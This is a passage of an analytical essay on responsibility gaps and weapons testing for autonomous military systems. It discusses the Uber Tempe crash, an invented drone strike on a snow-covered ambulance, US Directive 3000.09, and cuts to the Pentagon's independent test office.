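
Responsibility for harm in an untested case depends greatly on what people knew about the tests, although the case can look like a clear responsibility gap because nobody had seen the machine fail in that way. Suppose the truck kills the villager because rain has turned the dust on its lens to mud, and no test included a muddy lens.

If the developer knew about the missing test and kept quiet, the harm was foreseeable, because the developer knew that the truck might fail to detect people through mud, even without knowing the day or the victim. Matthias allows in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning elevator without properly advertising its dangers. If the developer told the army, then by Sparrow's argument, responsibility shifts to the people who chose to use the truck anyway. In both cases the missing test helps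 to identify who took the risk.

A developer who never thought of mud has a better excuse, but can still deserve blame if they could easily have learned of the risk. Mud is common on dirt roads, and a careful developer of an off-road truck would have thought of it.

The date-line failure that Wood describes happened in February 2007, when six F-22 fighters were crossing the Pacific and their computers crashed at the international date line. The aircraft lost navigation, fuel systems and some communications, but got home. Nobody seems to have known about the software error, but anyone looking at a map could have listed the date line as something to simulate. Wood imagines a manufacturer that did know about the error but feared public criticism, and so kept the aircraft away from the line until a war required them to cross it. That manufacturer could hardly claim that the failure was unforeseeable.

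Test statistics also weaken the claim that nobody could foresee the harm. Even after 300 test runs without a failure, a team can't rule out a failure rate of one in 200, and the Good–Turing estimate gives it reason to expect kinds of failure it hasn't seen yet. Matthias argues that statistics don't help to decide who is responsible, because knowing that 97 per cent of elevators perform within 1 per cent of their best doesn't rule out an error in any one of them.

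That is true of the individual error, but people often have to answer for risks whose victims they can't predict. A surgeon who knows that an operation kills one patient in 100 still has to justify operating, even though she can't say which patient will die. She would deserve blame if she hid the figure. The army's decision to send out the truck is similar, except that the villager never agreed to the risk.

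Matthias's argument is much stronger for a truck that keeps learning in service after its tests. But someone decided to let it keep learning, and that person could have required a new test after each change.

So the argument fails for most untested cases in which someone knew or should have known about the omission. It remains plausible when competent people looked hard for failures, disclosed what they had left out, and then encountered something none of them had reason to expect.

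### Control over risk

Some philosophers reply to Sparrow that commanders control more than he allows. Suppose a commander orders a drone to patrol a region and attack enemy vehicles. Without that order the drone would stay on the ground, so the commander controls whether it puts any vehicle there at risk, though not which vehicle it hits. Similarly, a man who throws a brick off a roof into a busy street isn't excused because he didn't choose whom it would hit.

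This reply is convincing about the duty to explain, but it doesn't show that the commander deserves blame whenever something goes wrong, because taking a risk can be right. If a commander sends medics to rescue wounded soldiers and one medic dies, the commander has to explain the order but may have done nothing wrong. Whether the drone's commander did wrong depends on how likely the drone was to hit civilians, what the commander knew about that risk, and what the attack could achieve.

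Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that commanders can be culpable if they deploy a system they know is unpredictable and it unlawfully kills innocent people. They also point out that gaps in blame existed before learning machines. In a large company or ministry, many people each contribute a little to a bad result, and each may have a reasonable excuse. AI adds participants and makes it harder for any of them to predict what the whole system will do.

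Their remedy is to design the whole arrangement of people and machines for *meaningful human control*, which has two conditions. *Tracking* requires the arrangement to respond to the reasons that matter to the relevant people, for example by breaking off an attack when soldiers surrender. *Tracing* requires at least one person in the chain of design, development and use to understand what the system can and can't do, and to be able and willing to answer for it. An army doesn't meet the tracing condition if its engineers understand the drone but don't care how the army uses it, while its operators care but don't understand the drone.

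*Tracing* is useful because an army can check it before anyone dies, by asking which officer would be responsible. But if that officer has never read the test report, the army has found someone to blame without meeting the condition.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, also want a named person to be responsible. Under their proposal for "blank check" responsibility, someone of sufficiently high rank agrees in advance to answer for whatever the machines do. Because this person volunteers, the proposal partly meets Sparrow's worry that armies would punish officers for things outside their control. A general who has to answer for every failure also has a good reason to read the test report, if they can refuse to deploy the machines. The agreement ensures that someone explains the failure and perhaps resigns, but it doesn't mean that person did wrong,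 so it deals mainly with the accountability gap.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a reply by Simpson and Müller, who accept that some harms will be nobody's fault. Society accepts that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable care. Simpson and Müller think it can accept the same from autonomous machines if the machines lower the total risk and keep each person's risk low, and if the tolerated failure rate is as low as technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that engineers would then decide what counts as low enough, and might honestly conclude that nobody is ever at fault. They compare this to medical negligence, where courts have moved away from relying only on doctors' opinions of other doctors.

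The comparison with bridges is also weaker where tests are incomplete, because bridge builders can point to accepted standards of reasonable care, while there is still no agreement on how much testing a neural network needs.

After these replies, a small responsibility gap remains. It covers harms from risks that people investigated competently, disclosed honestly and had good reason to take. Surgery and bridge building can cause such harms too, though the victims can usually find out what happened. A larger danger may be that people use the responsibility gap argument as an excuse. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, warns that commanders may treat AI systems as a pretext for giving up responsibility for their own judgement. If an officer orders an untested machine into a village and later says "the machine decided", the officer still made the decision to send it.

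### The duty to test first

Regan and Davidovic (2023), in *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, set out what a state owes before any harm occurs. Philosophers of war have traditionally asked when a state may go to war and how it may fight. A newer branch of the subject, *jus ante bellum*, concerns how a state may prepare. Regan and Davidovic argue that states may develop AI-enabled weapons to protect their people, but that before deploying them, states must test them rigorously for safety and reliability and review whether they can comply with international law.

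One argument is that a state must prepare for war in ways that limit the risk of starting an unjust war or fighting unjustly. Weapons that use AI increase both risks, because they can fail in conditions they weren't designed for and because operators may not understand why they recommend a target. Rigorous testing reduces these risks, so a state that skips it does wrong even if the weapon happens to work. On this view, an officer who deploys an untested drone has already wronged the people below it, just as a drunk driver who gets home safely has wronged everyone else on the road.

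Regan and Davidovic want testers to repeat some tests whenever a weapon goes to a new environment, and to compare the weapon with alternatives, including a human doing the same task. For especially risky uses, they prefer data from real conditions to simulated data, because commanders and operators will have better reason to trust the results. They also favour staged fielding, in which an army at first allows only the functions it has tested well.

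Regan and Davidovic accept that some risk of failure will remain because testers can't try every situation, and they want weapons that fail without causing harm. For example, a drone whose camera fails could fly home with its weapons locked.

A state under attack might object that it can't wait. Suppose missiles kill ten civilians a week, and a new interceptor would save half of them. Another 26 weeks of testing would mean 130 more deaths. If the interceptor has a hidden fault that would kill 20 people before the army repaired it, fielding it at once would still save 110 lives on balance. Sparrow's concern for the enemy's dignity hardly applies, because the interceptor targets missiles.

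This is a good argument for fielding some weapons early, but it depends on how many people the hidden fault would kill, which the state doesn't know. If the fault makes the interceptor shoot down an airliner with 200 people on board, early fielding causes more deaths than it prevents. An emergency can justify less testing, but it also makes testing for the worst failures more urgent. A few weeks spent testing how the interceptor responds to airliners and friendly aircraft would be much more useful than the same weeks spent improving the hit rate. The army could also close the airspace to civilian flights at first.

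The families under missile attack benefit from an interceptor that is deployed early, so they might agree to its risks. This argument is weaker for untested attack drones flown over a village across the border, because the villagers, like those on the convoy's route, bear a risk for someone else's benefit.

States that are not under attack may also claim that they can't wait. Regan and Davidovic describe a *security dilemma*, in which one state's new weapons make others feel less safe, so they hurry to field their own. AI makes this worse, because inspectors can count tanks but can't see the software inside them, and each side fears losing to a faster opponent before it can respond. Filler describes similar pressure on the United States, where fear of China's progress makes hesitation look dangerous.

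Regan and Davidovic therefore add a second duty, to develop weapons in ways that don't drive other states to skip testing. They suggest that governments stop talking about an "AI arms race", publish how they test without revealing technical details, and agree to keep autonomous systems out of some areas. Sharing safety methods is risky for a state because a rival may use them to build a more reliable weapon. But a rival's unreliable weapon also endangers that state's soldiers and civilians.

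### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving the car, a modified Volvo, and a safety operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The car was travelling at about 70 km/h, so it was then more than 100 metres away. Even with the convoy truck's reaction time and brakes, it could have stopped in less than 50 metres.

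But the software couldn't identify her. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time it changed the label it discarded the record of her earlier movement. Without that record it couldn't predict that she was about to cross the car's path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

The software detected an emergency a little over a second before the impact, then delayed braking for one second. The designers had built in this delay to prevent false alarms from making the car brake violently, and they relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own automatic emergency braking while its software was driving.

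The operator was looking at her phone for much of the time before the crash and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg. The Safety Board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had assessed the risks of its tests inadequately, supervised its operators poorly, and done too little about *automation complacency*, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Some months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one. The Board also listed Arizona's weak oversight of such tests and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did as contributing factors.

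Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death. In 2019, a county prosecutor concluded that there was no basis for criminal charges against the company. In 2020, prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. No one prosecuted the designers, the managers or the Arizona officials.

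The family received compensation, and the public received a detailed explanation from an independent body. Only one person received a criminal punishment. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls a human in this position a *moral crumple zone*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the person nearest to the machine absorbs the blame, which protects the machine and the organisation behind it.

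The term doesn't imply that the operator was innocent. Watching the road was her job, and the Safety Board judged that an attentive operator could probably have prevented the crash. But someone at Uber had decided to test unfinished software on a public road, with a safeguard that depended on one person staying alert for hours while almost nothing happened. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci assign some moral culpability to Uber for this decision, and some to the Arizona authorities, who had allowed the tests because they wanted to attract technology companies. They argue that both owed the family and the public an explanation of their choices.

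The Tempe crash is poor evidence for a responsibility gap. People cross roads away from crosswalks every day, so the failure to allow for them was easy to foresee, and simulating a pedestrian with a bicycle could have exposed it. The crash is better evidence for a partial accountability gap. A prosecutor could show what the operator was doing in the last few seconds, but the mistakes at Uber were spread over many months and many people, and perhaps no single manager was careless enough to face a criminal charge.

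Military operators can end up in the same position. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had about a minute to overrule a computer they had learned to trust. If an army always responds to incomplete testing by putting a human in charge of the last step, it also needs to test whether a human can do that job. It can measure this by putting real operators at real consoles in a simulator. If they catch only 60 out of 100 planted errors at the end of a long shift, the army can expect operators in that condition to miss about 40 per cent of such errors.

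### One strike and six decisions

In this invented case, an army uses armed drones against enemy supply trucks on a mountain road. When a drone selects a vehicle, an operator has eight seconds to cancel the strike. One morning, a drone selects an ambulance with snow covering the red cross on its roof. The operator doesn't cancel, and the strike kills four people.

| Who | What they knew | What they could have done |
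|---|---|---|
| Simulator supplier | Its program could show falling snow, but not snow lying on vehicles. The release notes said so. | Add the effect, or show a warning whenever a customer selected winter |
| Developer | In a winter trial, two engineers saw the software mistake snow-covered vans for trucks. Their manager postponed the repair and didn't tell the army. | Tell the army, retrain the software on winter photographs, or block attacks on snow-covered vehicles |
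| Tester | None of 4,000 simulated strikes included snow on a vehicle. Page 60 of the test report said so, but the summary said "passed". | Put the omission in the summary, or drive a snow-covered ambulance past an unarmed drone |
| Approving official | The official read only the summary, and approved the drone for all seasons because an offensive was close. | Ask what the tests had left out, or exclude snow from the approval |
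| Commander | It had snowed, and ambulances used the road. The approval listed no limits. | Ask about snow, or keep the drones away from the road that morning |
| Operator | The screen showed a white, box-shaped vehicle. The operator was supervising five other drones and had never trained with snow. | Cancel the strike |

The developer's manager deserves the most blame for knowing about this exact failure and keeping it from the only people who could have grounded the drone. The supplier deserves little, because it disclosed the limitation to its customer. The tester told the truth, but in a place where a busy official was unlikely to find it. The official could have stopped the drone but didn't ask an obvious question.

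The commander's position is less clear. An officer can't repeat every test and has to rely on approvals, but this one knew about the snow and the ambulances, which was reason enough to ask whether the system had been tested for them. The operator, though closest to the deaths, had the least chance of preventing them. If two drones select targets at once, the operator's eight seconds become four for each, and a white van under snow looks much like a white ambulance.

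Blaming one of the six doesn't reduce the blame on the others. At least four of them could each have prevented the strike alone, and none can excuse a failure to act by pointing out that others failed too. Each may also have assumed that the next person would catch the problem.

The answer would be different if the facts changed slightly. If the engineers had never seen the fault, nobody would have known that the drone confused snow-covered vehicles. But the tester and the official would still have known, or could easily have learned, that no one had checked, and most of the blame would fall on them. If the summary had included a clear warning, and the official had approved the drone because the offensive threatened thousands of people, the official would have knowingly accepted the risk. The families would then know whose decision to question, whether or not it was right.

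The case comes close to a true responsibility gap only if everyone did their job. Suppose the testers had covered real ambulances with snow and the drone had recognised them all, but it later failed because melting ice on one roof reflected the low sun in a pattern nobody had seen. The army would still owe an explanation and compensation, though it might be unable to name anyone who did wrong.

Investigators can tell these versions apart only if the records survive, including the drone's images, the software version, the engineers' messages and page 60. In *Autonomous Systems*, a NATO volume edited by Williams and Scharre, Tom Keeley proposes a method that would make this reconstruction easier by letting investigators audit and trace the algorithms behind a system's decisions. It would show how the drone's software processed the image, but not how the manager handled the engineers' warning.

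### State, commander and contractor

Philosophers have often discussed the responsibility gap without much attention to law. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* recommends legal scholar Neha Jain's survey of doctrines that might fill the gap. Three doctrines are relevant to the strike on the ambulance, and each has limits.

*State responsibility* means that a state answers under international law for what its armed forces do. If their conduct breaches the law, the state owes reparation, which can include money. Nobody has to prove which individual was at fault, so the state can't avoid responsibility by blaming the software or pointing to six people who each did a little wrong. State responsibility is therefore the best legal answer to the problem of many hands.

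There has to be a breach, however. The laws of war protect ambulances and require attackers to do everything feasible to check that a target is military. An honest and reasonable mistake may not break these rules. The army's failure to test the drone in snow is therefore important evidence, because it is hard to call a mistake reasonable if a morning of testing with a real ambulance would have revealed it. Claims are also hard to enforce, because the victims' own government usually has to bring them, and it may have no court to go to or may not want to quarrel with an ally.

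*Command responsibility* makes commanders criminally liable for crimes committed by their subordinates. It has three conditions:

- The commander had effective control over the people who committed the crime.
- The commander knew, or had reason to know, that they were about to commit it or had done so.
- The commander failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crime or punish the offenders.

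The doctrine doesn't fit the ambulance case well. It requires a crime by a subordinate, and a drone can't commit one, because war crimes require a guilty state of mind. The operator made a mistake and probably committed no war crime either. If an operator had recognised the ambulance and let the strike go ahead, and the commander knew that this operator had done the same before, the doctrine would apply. A court could also convict a commander directly for ordering an attack on civilians. A commander who is merely careless about what an untested machine might do may face military discipline but will often escape an international criminal court.

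The *government contractor defence* protects companies in the United States that supply the armed forces. The Supreme Court set it out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), after a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea and its co-pilot drowned. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The Court held that a supplier is not liable for a design defect if three conditions hold:

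- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to them.
- The supplier warned the government about dangers that the supplier knew and the government didn't.

If the army in the invented case were American, the developer would probably lose this defence, because its manager knew about the problem with snow and told nobody. Without the winter trial, the developer would have had nothing to disclose and would be in a much better position. The last condition covers only dangers that a supplier actually knows about, so it gives companies a reason to disclose known faults but not to look for unknown ones.

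The condition about specifications is hard to apply to a learned policy. Engineers can specify which way a hatch opens, but a contract for recognition software is more likely to require that it identify 95 per cent of trucks in a set of test images. The software can meet that requirement and still misidentify every snow-covered van. A court would have to decide whether the government approved the design that caused the deaths or only a test score, in which case the defence would be weaker.

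The families might never reach this dispute, because American law bars claims against the government that arise from combat in wartime, and some courts have extended similar protection to contractors. Armed forces sometimes pay bereaved families voluntarily, but they do so without admitting fault and have no duty to pay the next family the same amount.

A no-fault fund would be more reliable. The army could pay into it for every drone it buys, and the families would only have to show that a drone caused the deaths. Civilian law is partly similar, since European product liability rules can make a manufacturer pay for a defective product without proof of negligence. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that such schemes can draw attention away from blame and prevention, and that a rich company may simply pay and continue as before. If the case ended once the fund paid the ambulance crew's families,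 the manager's silence might never be discovered, and the drones could be flying over the same road after the next snowfall.

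## Who decides that a military system has been tested enough

In the invented case of the snow-covered ambulance, the developer's manager had postponed a repair, the approving official was preparing for an offensive, and the commander needed to stop enemy supply trucks. All three wanted the drone in the air when they judged it. *Independent judgment* of test evidence means someone who doesn't build, buy or need the weapon examines the results and can report that they aren't good enough.

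A pass is weaker evidence that a system is sound when the testers aren't independent, even if the tests are identical, and a commander who sees only the result can't tell how independent they were. Suppose half of all systems that reach final testing have a serious fault, and the tests reveal 80 per cent of these faults. If the testers report every fault they find, then out of 100 systems, 50 sound ones and 10 faulty ones pass, so one in six of the systems that pass has a serious fault. If testers who want the contract to go ahead explain away half the faults they find, 30 faulty systems pass along with the 50 sound ones, and the share rises to more than one in three.

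Several parties have reasons to end testing early. Makers want to be paid, procurement offices have promised dates and budgets, and a unit under attack may prefer an imperfect weapon to none. The unit's reason is often good, so independent testers usually advise and leave the decision to others. Testers can also be biased toward delay, because they may face an inquiry if they pass a faulty weapon but are rarely investigated if soldiers die while a good one is still being tested. They also know the system less well than the engineers who built it. It therefore makes sense to give testers all the engineers' data, and to give the testers' findings, unedited, to whoever accepts the residual risk.

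### What Directive 3000.09 demands

The main US rules on autonomous weapons are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which officials usually call Directive 3000.09. It replaced a 2012 version and covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It excludes unarmed vehicles, so it does not cover the convoy truck, even though the truck can kill a villager.

Under the directive, a weapon has to go through rigorous checks of its hardware and software and realistic tests, both during development and under operational conditions. Together with training and doctrine, these have to give "sufficient confidence" of three things:

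- The weapon works as expected in realistic surroundings, against an enemy who adapts and takes practicable countermeasures.
- It completes an attack within the time and area that the commander intended, and otherwise breaks off or asks the operator.
- It is robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures.

The directive attaches no number to "sufficient confidence". It defines minimising failures only as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job. A single number couldn't suit both a missile interceptor and a drone that hunts trucks. But without a number, one official can accept 300 failure-free runs and another can reject them, and both will have followed the directive. A programme can avoid this by writing down its own limit before the tests begin, when nobody knows which limit the weapon will meet.

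The directive mentions simulation mainly in connection with software changes after the first operational tests. Testers must check that a change hasn't weakened critical safety features, using automated tools such as simulation "whenever feasible". If the change gives a drone a new mode, they may have to run extra tests on that mode. If it alters how the drone switches between modes, they may have to test the whole weapon again. An update might require this if it left the searching and attacking modes unchanged but let the drone switch from searching to attacking on weaker evidence.

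Weapons must also allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person doesn't have to approve each strike. A Defense Department official says in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That claim goes further than the directive, which defines autonomous weapons as able to select and engage targets without further human intervention and sets out how to get one approved.

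The directive does require a demonstration, before fielding, that a weapon's controls, training and doctrine let people exercise their judgment. In the ambulance case, testers would have to put an operator in charge of six drones and find out whether the operator can notice a mistake within eight seconds.

### Two reviews and a waiver

Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon twice, before formal development and again before fielding, unless its intended use is exempt. In the first review, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff examine the weapon's design and test plans. In the second, the under secretary for acquisition takes the place of the under secretary for research and engineering, and the three officials must verify, among other things, that the tests assessed the weapon under realistic conditions,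 that someone will monitor it in service, and that lawyers have reviewed it.

Applied to the systems discussed so far, the rules give these results:

| System | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Convoy truck | No | It is unarmed, so the directive doesn't apply |
| Drone that completes an attack on a target its operator picked | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| Patriot battery defending a base under its crew's supervision | Probably not | An exemption covers supervised defence of bases against sudden or massed attacks |
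| Drone in the ambulance case | Yes | It selects its own targets and isn't defending a base or vehicle, and the operator's power to cancel doesn't make it semi-autonomous |

Exempt weapons still have to go through the tests, but they don't need the three officials' approval. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, which suggests that defensive weapons need outside attention as much as others do.

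The signatories don't work for the manufacturer, but they aren't fully independent. The under secretary for acquisition oversees the Pentagon's purchases, and the Vice Chairman is a senior officer of the forces that will use the weapon. The director of operational test and evaluation, who heads the Pentagon's independent test office, doesn't sign. The director sets standards, approves operational test plans for the programmes the office oversees, and judges whether those programmes have met the standards. The director also has a representative on the working group that supports the signatories. If the director finds the tests inadequate, the directive doesn't prevent the three signatories from approving the weapon.

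An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those in the original approval. Somebody has to decide what meets that standard, such as whether snow makes a mountain road substantially different. A military service can ask the working group whether a weapon needs review, but the directive doesn't require it to.

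In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials involved in the senior reviews can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive them. Other parts of the directive still require the weapon to be tested and examined by lawyers, but after a waiver the three officials no longer have to verify that this was done. Congress has since legislated on the notification of waivers, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

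Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the reviews work. Before the 2023 revision, no part of the department had triggered the full process, as Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the policy, confirmed in FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. This could mean that nobody had proposed a weapon that required the full process, or that programmes had designed or described their weapons to avoid it. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about particular weapons after the revision, the Pentagon declined to comment.

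### The order to rewrite the rules

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for revising the directive's definitions without replacing them. There is no public sign of a new edition since then, but the Pentagon may have issued one without releasing it, so outsiders can't be sure that the 2023 text is still in force.

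The memorandum tells national-security agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, but it also requires testing to assure that AI systems are reliable. It gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security, and asked for a plan that includes an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. Standard methods would support independent judgment, because a programme that has to use them can't pick the method that suits its weapon. However, the public may not see these methods, since the memorandum calls for publication only "where appropriate".

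The memorandum's definition of robustness is unusually demanding because a robust system has to keep up its performance in many different situations, even "outside intended operating conditions". The convoy truck's maker has declared that the truck needs 40 metres of visibility. Under this definition, testers would also have to find out what it does at 20 metres. But the memorandum doesn't specify what level of performance is enough, so a truck that merely stopped might qualify.

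A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid update could weaken reviews and lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also argued that American forces depend on bases in other countries, and that a host country might close those bases if an autonomous weapon killed its citizens. An enemy would therefore have a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident.

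Gallego gives no example of this and asks whether the Pentagon has assessed the danger. If he is right, testers can't rely on an average failure rate. They need to search for the most damaging trick, as they can search for the most damaging jamming.

Others want the rules to cover more software. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence of steps that leads to a strike, as a weapon system. The directive now excludes systems that aren't weapon systems, so a program that recommends targets may avoid its tests and reviews even if operators accept nearly every recommendation. The proposal would make it harder to approve a drone after testing only the drone. It would also give testers more work, because they would have to test the sensors, the advisory software and the people together.

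Congress may write some of these rules itself. In 2026, a Senate committee approved detailed provisions on autonomous weapons. In its version, the House committee asks the Pentagon to update the directive and gives the Pentagon more discretion. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the Senate draft's passage through the full Congress as uncertain.

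The Pentagon's revision of its targeting doctrine, made in April 2026 without an announcement, also affects what testers have to examine. According to a Bloomberg report on NDTV, the doctrine describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine also warns against relying on AI output without human oversight. The Pentagon maintains that its AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously.

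If humans become monitors, testers will need to measure how well real operators catch planted errors, as well as check that the software gives operators correct information.

The other change is a proposed Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026 to bring the military's scattered drone efforts together. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it should begin operating by October 2027 and that its planners want powers to buy equipment. A command that both buys drones and leads their use in war would have two reasons to approve them. The milestones Vincent lists cover staffing, legislation and a commander, but not testing. Directive 3000.09 already gives the head of US Special Operations Command the same testing duties as the military services, and the Pentagon could give the head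 of the new command those duties too. The Pentagon would still need someone outside the command to judge the results.

### Cuts to the independent test office

Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983. The military services run most tests, and the office reviews their plans and results and reports to Congress. On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to give up any functions that were redundant or not required by law and to cut its civilian staff. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the consequences in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

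| Authorised civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole office | 126 | 30 | 45 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |

By January 2026, cyber and space had recovered much of their staff, while land warfare had about a quarter of its former posts. Some accounts of the cut give different totals because they count people instead of authorised posts. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), 106 of the 126 posts were filled. Military Times reported in 2025 that the office had 82 civilians and 12 military staff before the order.

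The office's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. It had ranged from 237 to 266 in the four years before the cut. (Breaking Defense gives 173 as the number before the removals, but GAO's yearly figures show it was the number afterwards.) Even so, there were almost four programmes for every authorised civilian post in January 2026, compared with about two before the order. These are rough averages, because the posts include administrators.

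Some of the removed programmes had finished testing, ended or merged with others, so the drop of 92 overstates the loss of oversight. In other cases, the office decided it no longer needed to oversee the programme. That decision is harder to assess, because an office that has just lost most of its staff has a motive to reduce its workload.

Oversight is weakest for weapons that the Pentagon wants quickly. The *middle tier of acquisition* is a procedure that skips some of the usual steps in developing and fielding equipment. In February 2026, the office's list included only 15 of about 110 active middle-tier programmes, according to a Military Times report on the audit. The office's action officers, who assess individual weapons, told GAO that the services could use this procedure to avoid operational and live-fire tests that the law otherwise requires.

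Directive 3000.09 applies however the Pentagon buys a weapon, so an autonomous weapon among the other 95 or so would still need realistic tests. But the service that wants the weapon would run and judge those tests, and any senior officials who reviewed the weapon would depend on the service's judgment.

The action officers also told GAO that they had more programmes to assess, in fields that some of them didn't know, and that this made hidden faults more likely to reach the troops. Electronic warfare was one of the gaps, and a serious one for autonomous systems, because someone who doesn't understand jamming can't easily tell whether a simulated jammer behaves like a real one. A stopped support contract also disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months.

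These officers have an interest in a larger office, but they also know best which test reports they no longer have time to read, and the office's records confirm the cuts. The audit shows an increased risk of fielding faulty weapons, but it doesn't identify one that reached troops with a fault the office would have caught before the cuts. Such a case would be hard to find because the people most likely to recognise it have left.

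The Pentagon also can't count on its AI programmes to fill the gap with their own checks. In October 2026, GAO published a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets. Three of the ten didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, and four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten are too few to represent 300. But if a programme puts off planning for monitoring, its system may not record the data that monitoring requires.

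The team that teaches these principles across the department was allowed to hire ten people and had filled three of the posts by February. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendation to deal with the shortage, but according to the survey's report, the department was unlikely to fill the vacancies.

### Test reports behind a login

The test office has also removed its reports from public view. Readers now need a Defense Department identity card to see them, including annual reports that had been online for years. A department official said the reports were removed because foreign adversaries could use AI to assemble detailed profiles of American weaknesses, according to Military Times. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to Hegseth demanding an explanation. The law still requires the office to publish the annual reports it sends to Congress.

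The official's concern is reasonable in principle. Someone who read in one report that a drone loses its way in dust, and in another that its radio is weak, could work out how to attack it, and software can now search thousands of pages for such combinations. But rivals had years to copy the old reports, so removing them does little good. In new reports, the office could leave out the details of a weakness and still publish whether the weapon met its requirements and how much it was tested.

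Secrecy also removes a check on everyone who approves weapons. Members of Congress can still receive the reports, but outside engineers can't point out that a test left out winter conditions, and soldiers' families can't learn whether the Pentagon knew about a fault. To show why openness matters, the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, recalls that Congress gave the office responsibility for live-fire testing in 1986 after Army officials had allegedly misled lawmakers about the performance of the Bradley, an armoured troop carrier.

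### The argument for speed

Hegseth justified the cuts by saying that the test office performed "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that removing them would save more than $300 million a year. The military services kept their own test teams. In November 2025, Hegseth gave a broader reason for changing how the Pentagon buys weapons: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

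Delaying a military system until the last tests are done may lead to more deaths than its remaining faults would, as with an interceptor that could save civilians from missiles. Duplicate reviews lengthen the delay without adding information.

This is a strong argument for cutting duplicate tests, but it only weakly supports removing the people who can identify them. It also separates the risk of buying a poor weapon from the risk of using one, although any fault the tests miss will still be in the weapon when it enters service.

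The $300 million saving is also only 0.02 per cent of the $1.5 trillion budget the Pentagon proposed for 2027. Senator Jack Reed called the reorganisation "reckless and damaging". Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that campaigns against government waste, argues that the cuts will cost more than they save. Settling this would require comparing the cost of the office with the cost of the faults it finds, and neither side has published such a calculation.

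The case for speed is strongest in defence against drones, because a base could be attacked that same night. In a memo of 28 September 2026, Hegseth told officials to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a counter-drone weapon. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. If testing indicates a low or manageable risk, officials are to grant temporary or conditional approval while the paperwork continues, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*.

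Much of this is sensible, because a second identical review finds little and a temporary approval can work like an expiry date if someone enforces it. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a reprint of the Pentagon's announcement, adds that the memo doesn't authorise compromises to public safety. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that the Pentagon issued a corrected copy of the guidance in November.

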